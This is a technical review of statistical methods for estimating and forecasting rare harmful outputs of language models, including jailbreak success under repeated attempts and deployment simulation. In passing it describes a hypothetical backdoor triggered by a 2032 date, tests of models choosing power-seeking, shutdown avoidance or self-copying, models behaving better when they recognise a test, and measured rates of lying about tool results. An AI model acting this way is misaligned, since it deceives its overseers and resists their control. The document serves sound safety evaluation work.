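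In the main example, the model writes code to compare secret passwords, and 124 of 1,024 answers fail at a setting of 4.5. The model is at 0 before safety training and at −1 after it. If the slope were 1.5, the estimated failure rate would be $0.121 \times e^{-1.5 \times 4.5}$, or 0.014%, before safety training and 0.003% after. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change the second estimate by more than 40%. As a check, ALE also calculates an importance sampling estimate from the same answers.

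Yang and colleagues' iterative unalignment trains a copy of the model to fail more often while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. The penalty increases when the effective sample size is too low. The copy then serves as the altered model for ordinary importance sampling. Training requires no examples of the failure, only a signal that increases as failure becomes more likely.

| Method | Where the failures come from | Rarest rate tested | Reported error |
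|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Original model, with promising partial answers copied | About 1 in 80,000 | Average of repeated runs 1% to 4% off for the best versions |
| ALE | One altered model, followed by extrapolation | A few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of 3 |
| Iterative unalignment | A copy trained to fail | About 1 in a billion | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 for a typical event |

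### When the altered model misses a kind of failure

Reichherzer and colleagues tested extrapolation and importance sampling against direct counts. For short pieces of code, where failures take a single form, importance sampling with Angell and colleagues' selection rule was the most accurate. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but it needed about four times as many judged answers. Reichherzer and colleagues applied the rule to their own altered models, so this is not a full test of Angell and colleagues' method.

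The result was different for whole functions, which can fail in several ways. For one model with a failure rate of 0.012%, none of the failing programs in the direct sample appeared among the altered model's failures. The two importance sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low, while ALE's was 1.3 times too high. For another model, a single rare failure made one importance sampling estimate 11 times too high. ALE also made large errors, with one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. When the altered model produced nearly all the kinds of failure in the direct sample, importance sampling was more accurate than ALE for every model.

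In a separate experiment, a single answer accounted for 99.1% of an importance sampling estimate. When Reichherzer and colleagues sampled from a model altered slightly more, that answer did not appear, and the new estimate was 283 times too low. This model still produced plenty of failures, so counting failures alone would not have revealed the error.

Some of the missed failures may not have been dangerous. One task asks for a function that converts a data file, and tests for the security flaw of loading the file unsafely. In the direct samples for two of the models, all 13 failing functions loaded the file safely but mishandled an error message, and the automatic test still counted them as failures. The altered model mostly made unsafe loading more common, so importance sampling missed failures that a human judge might not have counted.

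Changing the definition of a failure after sampling can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues collected samples using a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same answers. The rate from direct sampling rose from 0.0044% to 0.029%, but Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.012%, which is 58% below the direct rate. The altered model had concentrated on stories scoring above 5 and produced too few between 3 and 5. Weighted Ensemble was within 15% of the direct rate, and most versions were within about 2%. Evaluators who use importance sampling therefore can't test a lower threshold just by recounting stored answers, and may need to choose a new altered model and sample again.

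### What the reported errors measure

Weighted Ensemble's reported error of 1% is weak evidence of its accuracy. The figure compares the average of about 40 runs with a direct estimate, but individual runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 times the failure rate. The direct estimate is also uncertain, because it is based on only 13 failures in roughly one million answers. The true rate could be from 0.0007% to 0.0021%. That range includes the average estimate from every method except the deliberately uninformative one.

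Variation between runs is a better measure of Weighted Ensemble's gain. Its best versions needed about half as many answers as direct sampling to reach the same precision. By the same measure, Angell and colleagues' method did worse than direct sampling on this task.

That is weak evidence against Angell and colleagues' method, however, because Liu and colleagues probably did not reproduce it. Importance sampling uses an altered model that fails more often than the original, but on StrongREJECT requests about disinformation, Liu and colleagues' altered model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original.

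ALE's tests use only models with at least five failures in the direct count. This avoids comparisons based on a single failure but excludes the rarest rates. Five failures in 50,000 answers are compatible with rates from about 0.003% to 0.023%, so such a count can confirm an estimate only to within about a factor of three. All the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and short coding tasks.

Yang and colleagues have much better reference rates because they chose events whose probability they could calculate. Most of their 319 events are whether a particular token appears in a short text. The model gives that token's probability at every step, even when it picks another, so each text helps estimate the rate even if the token never appears. The standard errors for the rarest of these events are about 1%. The test is statistically convincing, but this calculation isn't available for harmful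 answers. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

### When direct sampling is cheaper

Iterative unalignment saves the most computation when failures are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues calculated how many texts each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, direct sampling from GPT-2 needed about 87 million ten-token texts, while iterative unalignment needed about 350. Including the training of the altered model, direct sampling took about 1,750 times as much computation as iterative unalignment.

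Direct sampling used less compute than iterative unalignment at a probability of about one in 10,000. For an event that required three tokens to appear in a set order, with a probability of 0.0103%, iterative unalignment needed 256 texts instead of 29,000, but training brought its total compute to 2.4 times that of direct sampling. For similar events, iterative unalignment began to use less compute than direct sampling at about three in 100,000, and at about one in a million it used 1/35 as much. When the three tokens could appear in any order, it still used 1.8 times as much compute as direct sampling at eight in 100,000, because the altered model had to cover more ways for the event to happen.

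These figures cover only computing. If a person or an expensive model has to judge each answer, a method that judges fewer answers can be worthwhile at higher failure rates. ALE judges 1,024 answers for each case and uses a few thousand unjudged ones to choose the setting. But it needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model, and Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights. Outside evaluators who can only send requests to a hosted model usually have neither. Weighted Ensemble can work without either if the service lets evaluators continue partial answers, but it then has to group those answers by the judge's score alone. In the toxic-story test, that version needed more than twice as many answers as direct sampling for the same precision.

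## When the ranking of estimators depends on the penalty

To choose among methods for estimating rates of rare failures, evaluators need to score each method's errors. An estimate ten times too low can hide a danger, while one ten times too high can raise a false alarm. Which method ranks first can depend on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes each kind of error.

### A benchmark with known answers

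*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces a benchmark in which the right answers are known. It uses three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a random string of tokens and outputs the single most likely next token. An estimator has to work out how often that output will be a particular target token. The studies in the previous section mostly kept the prompt fixed and sampled different answers, whereas here the inputs vary and each has only one possible output.

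The inputs follow eight recipes, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. For each recipe and model, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The estimators could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs. Direct sampling with that many runs would usually never produce the target token.

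Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target. One raises the probability of each input token according to how much that token increases the chance of the target, treating every position separately. The other changes an input one token at a time and scores the whole string, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination. If none of the sampled inputs produces the target, there are no successes to weight and the estimate is exactly zero.

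Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) was the best of these in the original study. It records the final activations for about 65,000 random inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and calculates the share that would produce the target. It uses sorting to avoid checking each combination.

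QLD can therefore give a positive estimate without finding any input that produces the target. But it assumes the two parts are independent, when its calculation only ensures that they are uncorrelated. If a strong first part usually comes with a second part that suppresses the target, QLD counts combinations that never occur and overestimates the probability.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an extreme case where searching for inputs is hopeless. The model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone could estimate the code's probability by treating the outputs as random. Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* describes a more worrying model, which behaves well until it infers from its input that the year is 2032. Testers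 might never write 2032 news stories convincing enough to trigger the bad behavior, but a method that examines the model's internals might still find the trigger.

### What an error costs

Ordinary squared error is useless for probabilities this small. A tenfold overestimate costs 100 million times as much for a token with a probability of one in 100,000 as for one with a probability of one in a billion, so the rarest tokens would hardly affect the score. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $\theta$ to the estimate $\hat\theta$:

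$$\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta}-\ln\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta}-1$$

ARC's summary inverts the ratio, which would reverse the penalties for high and low estimates. Another option is squared log error, $(\ln\hat\theta-\ln\theta)^2$, which gives the same penalty to estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor.

| Estimate | Itakura-Saito loss | Squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 47.7 |
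| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 47.7 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite |

The Itakura-Saito loss penalizes an estimate that is 1,000 times too high less than one that is ten times too low. ARC chose this loss because it is sensitive to small probabilities and, unlike squared log error, is a proper scoring rule. Suppose an evaluator thinks a failure's probability is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. Reporting the average, about one in 200,000, minimizes the expected Itakura-Saito loss. Reporting one in a million, about a fifth of the average, minimizes the expected squared log error.

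### Correcting the estimates before scoring them

A single estimate of zero makes a method's average loss infinite under either rule. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton applied a fitted correction, $a\hat\theta^{\,c}+b$, to each method's estimates before scoring them. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately for each method and input recipe to minimize the Itakura-Saito loss. The constant $b$ replaces zeros with a positive number, while $a$ and $c$ remove consistent bias. For example, if a method always overestimates fivefold, setting $a$ to 0.2 removes the error entirely.

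The correction penalizes methods only lightly for returning zeros. If a method returned zero for every token, the best correction would replace each zero with the average true probability. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a log scale across the benchmark's range, this average would be about one in a million and the loss would be about 2.4, compared with 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low.

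Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in real use. As a safeguard, Wu and Hilton use leave-one-out fitting, correcting each token's estimate using only the other 255 tokens. This prevents a token's true probability from influencing its own corrected estimate, but it still requires the true probabilities of the other tokens, which are just as rare.

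The correction is easier to defend as a way to compare how informative the methods' estimates are. Estimates that are always five times too high are more informative than estimates that are sometimes right and sometimes 1,000 times too low, and they score better after the correction. Evaluators could also learn a correction from more common tokens, whose probabilities they can measure with little compute. Parulekar and Liu tuned their own method on such tokens. But QLD's overestimates grow as tokens become rarer, so a correction learned this way would probably be too small for the rarest ones.

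With the correction, both input-search methods beat QLD under both losses, and Hilton described methods of this kind as "in the lead" in a talk. Parulekar and Liu found that without the correction, QLD had a much lower average loss than either input-search method on all three models. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's estimates, so the correction may not explain the entire reversal.

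### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu score uncorrected estimates with what they call the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

$$\theta^{\,\alpha-2-\gamma}\int_{\theta}^{\hat\theta}\frac{u-\theta}{(u+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,du$$

The integral adds up a penalty at every point between the true value and the estimate. The penalty near zero grows as $\alpha$ increases, so a high $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more. At $\alpha = 1.5$, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high both have a loss of about 3. At $\alpha = 2$, the loss is almost the same as Itakura-Saito. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same for rare and common tokens when $\gamma$ is zero, and gives rarer tokens more weight when $\gamma$ is positive.

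The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero, and it also sets the size of the penalty for that estimate. With the value Parulekar and Liu used at $\alpha = 2$, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 3,000 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 30 million if it is one in 100,000. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times larger cuts both penalties roughly tenfold. The scores of methods that often return zero therefore depend more on $\varepsilon$ than on the methods themselves. Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude and found that this hardly affected the comparison between the two leading methods.

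One of those is QLD and the other is the paper's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activations from random inputs and scores each by how close the target is to being the model's top choice. It keeps the best 40%, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves the copies at random without letting any score fall below the cutoff for that 40%. It then raises the cutoff and repeats until the target is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round, so 18 rounds at 40% would give a probability of about one in 15 million.

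The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations, and the assumed thickness of its tails strongly affects the estimates. In a test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with the tails Parulekar and Liu chose, compared with 11 estimates with the thinner tails of a normal distribution.

### The ranking reverses

The table shows the average loss over the eight input recipes, with $\gamma$ set to zero. Lower is better.

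| Penalty | Model | Better input-search method | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions (α = 1.5) | 1 layer | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 layers | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 layers | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Harsher on underestimates (α = 2) | 1 layer | 84,000 | 8 | 670 |
| | 2 layers | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| | 4 layers | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

GA-AMLS scores better than QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and recipe when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, but QLD scores better in all 24 when underestimates are penalized more. QLD's estimates are usually too high, and overestimates are penalized only lightly at $\alpha = 2$. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few very low ones dominate its score. The ranking also reverses between the two older losses, with GA-AMLS having the lower squared log error on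 all three models and QLD the lower Itakura-Saito loss.

The advantage of GA-AMLS under equal penalties is also less general than the averages suggest. The probabilities treated as true are estimates from 4.3 billion inputs, so a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times, and its estimated probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. On the two larger models, QLD was better for tokens more common than about one in two million, and GA-AMLS was better for rarer ones.

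All of these scores are poor. A guess of one in 10 million for every token would never be more than 100 times too high or too low, so with equal penalties its penalty would be at most 16.2 on any token, which is lower than the best average in the table (17.3 before rounding). This guess relies on the benchmark's range, which an evaluator would not know in practice. But the comparison suggests that the raw estimates are too unreliable to use as they are, even if they contain useful information about which tokens are rarer. Wu and Hilton's corrected scores are better evidence on whether they do, because ARC compared those scores with the best constant guess and found that QLD and the input-search methods did better.

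### Which errors an audit can afford

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on what the estimate is for. In an audit for catastrophic failures, a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, so QLD's tendency to overestimate is an advantage. QLD is also faster, taking about 1.3 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with almost seven minutes for GA-AMLS.

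However, QLD sometimes underestimates. At $\alpha = 2$, even an estimate of 100% for a one-in-a-billion token gives a loss of only about 20, so an average loss of 2,000 has to come from severe underestimates. Most of that average comes from the hexadecimal inputs. A low QLD estimate is therefore somewhat reassuring, but it is not a safe upper limit.

GA-AMLS suits an audit that has to avoid false alarms. If a company investigates every failure with an estimated probability above one in a million, a method that overestimates 1,000-fold will lead it to investigate failures that happen once in a billion inputs. The company could use QLD to screen many possible failures and run GA-AMLS only on those that QLD flags. It would still miss any failure that either method badly underestimated.

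The loss can also favor overestimates so strongly that its rankings are not useful. For catastrophic-risk audits, Parulekar and Liu suggest an $\alpha$ between 3 and 6. At 3, a tenfold underestimate is penalized 100 times as much as a tenfold overestimate, and at 6 about 350,000 times as much. But at 3, no overestimate, however large, can be penalized more than a twofold underestimate. A method that put every probability at 100% would rank above one whose estimates were all a third of the true value, although only the second could be used to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The loss is still proper, so the problem arises only when ranking methods that are all wrong. Evaluators who use such a high $\alpha$ should also check whether a method gives higher estimates for more common failures.

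They also suggest setting $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 for these audits. At $\gamma = 2$, a one-in-a-billion token has 100 million times the weight of a one-in-100,000 token, so the score depends mostly on the tokens whose true probabilities are least certain.

### What one-token failures leave out

The benchmark's failures are single tokens, which a developer could block with a simple filter. Dangerous behavior usually takes a whole answer or a series of actions, which is why the studies in the previous section, including the one by Liu and colleagues, sample complete responses. The benchmark's inputs are also unlike real prompts, because the recipes draw each token independently.

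The activation methods, QLD and GA-AMLS, can also count activations that no actual text would produce, a weakness the benchmark can only partly reveal. Evaluators can check the estimate for a small model against billions of real inputs, but for a large model they could not tell whether a high estimate came from a real danger or from impossible activations.

Parulekar and Liu have not tested whether either method's errors follow the same pattern in larger models. The advice to use QLD for cautious audits depends on QLD usually overestimating. It does so in these small models because of how the two parts of an activation happen to be related. If the parts tended to favor the target together in a larger model, QLD would underestimate, because it treats them as independent.

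## Forecasting the worst query among a million from a few hundred

After release, users send queries that nobody tested, and some will be riskier than anything in the test set. If one query in 100,000 reliably draws a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, while a million user queries will contain about ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast how risky the worst of the million will be in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure how close the model comes to failing on each test query and extrapolate from the queries where it comes closest.

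### A risk score for each query

A test with one answer per query shows only whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues instead use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the harmful behavior. Two queries the model refused in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a hundred and one in a billion.

Let $Q(n)$ be the level of elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$, and the task is to forecast $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$. Even a perfect forecast would not match the worst query exactly, because a set of $n$ queries has a 37% chance of containing none that reach $Q(n)$.

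Before extrapolating, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 99% has 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability below 100%.

Their Gumbel-tail method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share $S$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line:

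$$\ln S = a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score stands for a share of about one in 1,000 and the tenth for about one in 100. To forecast the worst of a million queries, they extend the line to a share of one in a million and read off the score. Since $a$ is negative, solving for the probability gives a power law, with $c = -1/a$ and a constant $C$:

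$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

Extreme value theory partly explains why we might expect this shape. For a wide class of distributions, the highest of many values follows one of three limiting forms, and the Gumbel form, which has a tail index of zero, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel form by analogy with training. A language model's loss, which is a negative log probability, tends to fall as a power of the computation used in training. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so the negative log probability of the worst query might fall in the same way. This makes the straight line plausible but does not prove it, and the tail index can change a lot with the scale and the threshold, as it did for Zhou's toxicity scores.

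### One extrapolation to a million

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a negative log probability of 10, which means it draws a harmful answer about once in 22,000 attempts. A million queries is 1,000 times as many. With an exponent $c$ of 0.20, the negative log probability falls to $10 \times 1{,}000^{-0.20}$, or 2.5, so the worst query is forecast to draw a harmful answer about 8% of the time. With an exponent of 0.15, it falls only to 3.5, and the forecast is about 3%.

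The shape of the curve affects the forecast as much as its slope does. If the scores follow a bell curve that matches the first line's height and slope at 1,000 queries, the forecast at a million is about 4% instead of 8%. The two curves separate slowly, so a test of 1,000 queries gives little evidence about which is right.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on two kinds of behavior. For misuse, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Sampling many answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so they calculated the probability that the model being tested would reply with one fixed sentence containing the key information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

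For misaligned actions, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular use. The same model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Here the elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks that option under a given system prompt.

They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the share of queries above a threshold, such as an elicitation probability of 50%, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, which is equivalent to assuming that the negative log probabilities are log-normal. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted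 from the log scale they used.

| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel-tail | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the worst system prompt | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
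| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

The 47-fold error is an average over many good forecasts and some very bad ones. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts for the worst misuse query were within a factor of ten. If that share covers the same forecasts as the table, the other 28% must have been off by more than 1,000-fold on average. The typical error fell from about 100-fold with 100 test queries to about 22-fold with 1,000, while the log-normal error stayed above 200-fold.

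The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better for misuse, but the methods differ in two ways. The log-normal method assumes a different shape and fits it to all the queries, most of which are harmless, instead of the top ten. Fitting the log-normal method's bell curve to only the highest scores would show how much of the improvement comes from the Gumbel-tail method's straight line.

Which method is more accurate can depend on how error is measured, as with the estimators in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. When Jones and colleagues combined the misaligned-action results over sets of ten questions, the Gumbel-tail method had the lower error on a log scale (0.10 against 0.14), but the log-normal method had the lower absolute error (0.06 against 0.07).

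A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. Researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word. Forecasts of the worst query were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst future query would be no worse than the worst test query. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast exceeded 50% three quarters of the time. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and included only substances for which the model was not already easy to jailbreak.

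### What ten scores can support

Jones and colleagues report results only for lines fitted to the ten highest scores. Ten scores are the top 10% of a test with 100 queries but the top 1% of a test with 1,000. Using more scores reduces random error but includes more ordinary queries, whose scores may not lie on the same line as the extreme ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated how much error remains when the tail is a straight line. With the settings that Jones and colleagues appear to have used, an exponent fitted to ten scores is on average 1.32 times the true one, so a true exponent of 0.15 would give a fitted exponent of about 0.20. In the earlier example, this overestimate alone would turn a correct forecast of 3% into 8%.

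Individual fits also vary widely around that average. Schwarzer and Niekum's error figures imply that the fitted exponent's standard deviation is about half the true exponent. If the true exponent is 0.15, a typical fit could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28, and the forecast at a million queries anywhere from 1% to 24%. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range with their forecasts and list adding one as future work.

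Two less visible choices contribute to the upward bias. First, the method assigns each score a fixed share of queries that exceed it. For example, it treats the top score in a test of 1,000 as if exactly one query in 1,001 exceeded it, when the real share varies from test to test. Second, Jones and colleagues fit the shares to the scores, which always gives a higher forecast than fitting the scores to the shares, unless all ten points lie exactly on a line. These choices probably help explain why only 34% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts for the worst misuse query were too low, compared with 72% of the log-normal ones. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias for a straight tail, but much of the random error remains.

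For real user prompts, they used the 50 highest of 250 scores, because the top ten would have left too much random error even with a straight tail.

### Measuring the risk instead of using a stand-in

The probability that a model outputs one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because the model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. A query could be very likely to draw useful instructions but almost never draw that exact sentence, so an accurate forecast for the sentence could still greatly underestimate the risk of harm.

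Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with the estimated probability that a judge would find an answer harmful, which they obtained by importance sampling. They took the 7,725 paraphrases of StrongREJECT requests and randomly assigned 30% to a test set and 70% to a set standing in for future use. To forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ future queries would have a risk above $\tau$, they used

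$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with a risk of $\tau$ or less. Their plot shows the forecasts closely following the results for the held-out queries at several thresholds, though they publish no error figures.

This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The random split also put paraphrases of almost every request in both sets, so most held-out queries were rewordings of requests the researchers had already tested. Keeping all paraphrases of a request in the same set would have shown whether the forecast works for new requests.

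The formula also uses no fitted curve, so it can't forecast a risk higher than the highest in the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries has a risk above $\tau$, the forecast chance of seeing one among 5,400 future queries is zero. By the rule of three, up to 0.13% of queries could still be above $\tau$, and at 0.13% the chance would be 99.9%. Forecasting risks higher than any in the test still requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line. Angell and colleagues suggest using their risk estimates as inputs to the Gumbel-tail method, but did not test the combination.

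### More attempts at the same queries

An attacker can also keep repeating a query that has already failed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in many attempts. They assume that the requests' chances of success per attempt follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most probable, which is called a Beta-Binomial fit. If $A_n$ is the measured success rate after $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

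$$A_N = 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the remaining 40% halves by 1,000 attempts, so the forecast success rate is 80%.

A simpler method puts each request's measured success rate into the formula for independent attempts. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, so its forecasts are usually too low. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. In forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000, the average error was 1.7 percentage points for the Beta-Binomial method and 12.0 for the simpler method.

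The small average error is partly due to easy cases. In six of the 12 combinations, more than 97% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, so no forecast for them could be more than three points too high. The largest error was six points, for a combination that reached 89%. The forecast also covered only a tenfold increase in attempts. The formula always approaches 100% as attempts increase, so over a much longer range its forecast would eventually be too high if a model never answers some requests.

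The Beta-Binomial forecast depends mainly on the most resistant requests, because those determine how quickly the last refusals disappear, while the Gumbel-tail forecast depends on the least resistant ones. So a good fit for one isn't evidence that the other will work, and Feng and colleagues' results can't show how risky an untested query will be.

### Queries unlike any in the test

All three forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new uses as models improve. Even a small change can matter. If one query in 10,000 is of a new and dangerous kind, the overall mix barely changes, but a million queries contain about 100 of that kind.

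The forecast can also fail when the distribution stays the same, because a small test may miss a rare kind of query by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which users try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts are especially effective attacks found by automated search. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the fitted line is based on no data about the worst prompts, however well it fits the ordinary ones. The squared error more than quadrupled when they instead drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the later prompts from the other kinds.

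They found the same direction of error in real prompts, using messages to ChatGPT marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. The upward bias from fitting ten points therefore isn't a safety margin, because a tail that bends upward or contains a rare kind of query can easily cause a larger error in the opposite direction.

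Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its risk scores are easier to extrapolate. With training designed to change the model as little as possible, the squared error on the toxic prompts fell to about a third of its original value. The training changes the system as well as the reported number, and it requires a large set of scored queries.

Evaluators can check part of a forecast by fitting the line to a tenth of their test set and predicting the highest score in the rest. Jones and colleagues ran a larger version of this check, but their largest collections contained 100,000 queries. They argue that forecasting for billions takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but on that plot a billion queries is twice as far from 1,000 as a million is. A kind of query that appears once in ten million would also probably be missing from every set they used to check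 the line.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, which searches for high-risk prompts and estimates their total probability under an explicitly defined distribution of prompts. This avoids extrapolating a fitted line beyond the data, but the estimate describes real use only as well as the chosen distribution does.

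## Predicting misbehaviour rates before release and checking them afterwards

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on held-out queries that a model had written. A company that releases a model can run a harder test, because it can soon measure how often the model misbehaves in real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for several of OpenAI's models, using a method called deployment simulation.

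### Replaying old conversations

To forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT users' conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They picked user messages at random, cut each conversation off after the chosen message and had GPT-5.4 write the next answer. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about what a tool had returned. The share of answers it flagged was the forecast. After the release, the same judge with the same instructions graded GPT-5.4's answers to real users.

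The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 are with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

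Replayed conversations have a realistic mix of topics, and models rarely recognize them as tests. A model that does recognize a test may behave better than it would with users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Forecasts from March and April

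The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes only for GPT-5.4, and they did so twice. They publicly registered the first version on March 6, 2026, which they say was before the release. Their measurement period began on March 12, supposedly seven days after the release, which would put the release on March 5, but they registered the forecasts before the measurement period in either case. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, more than three weeks after the period had ended. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

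The main results use the April version. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered, while the paper uses the more cautious term "outcome-blinded".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document dated March 5, gives pre-release forecasts for 11 of the categories. The table compares some of them with the later forecasts and the measured rates, all per 100,000 answers.

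| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | March forecast | April forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |

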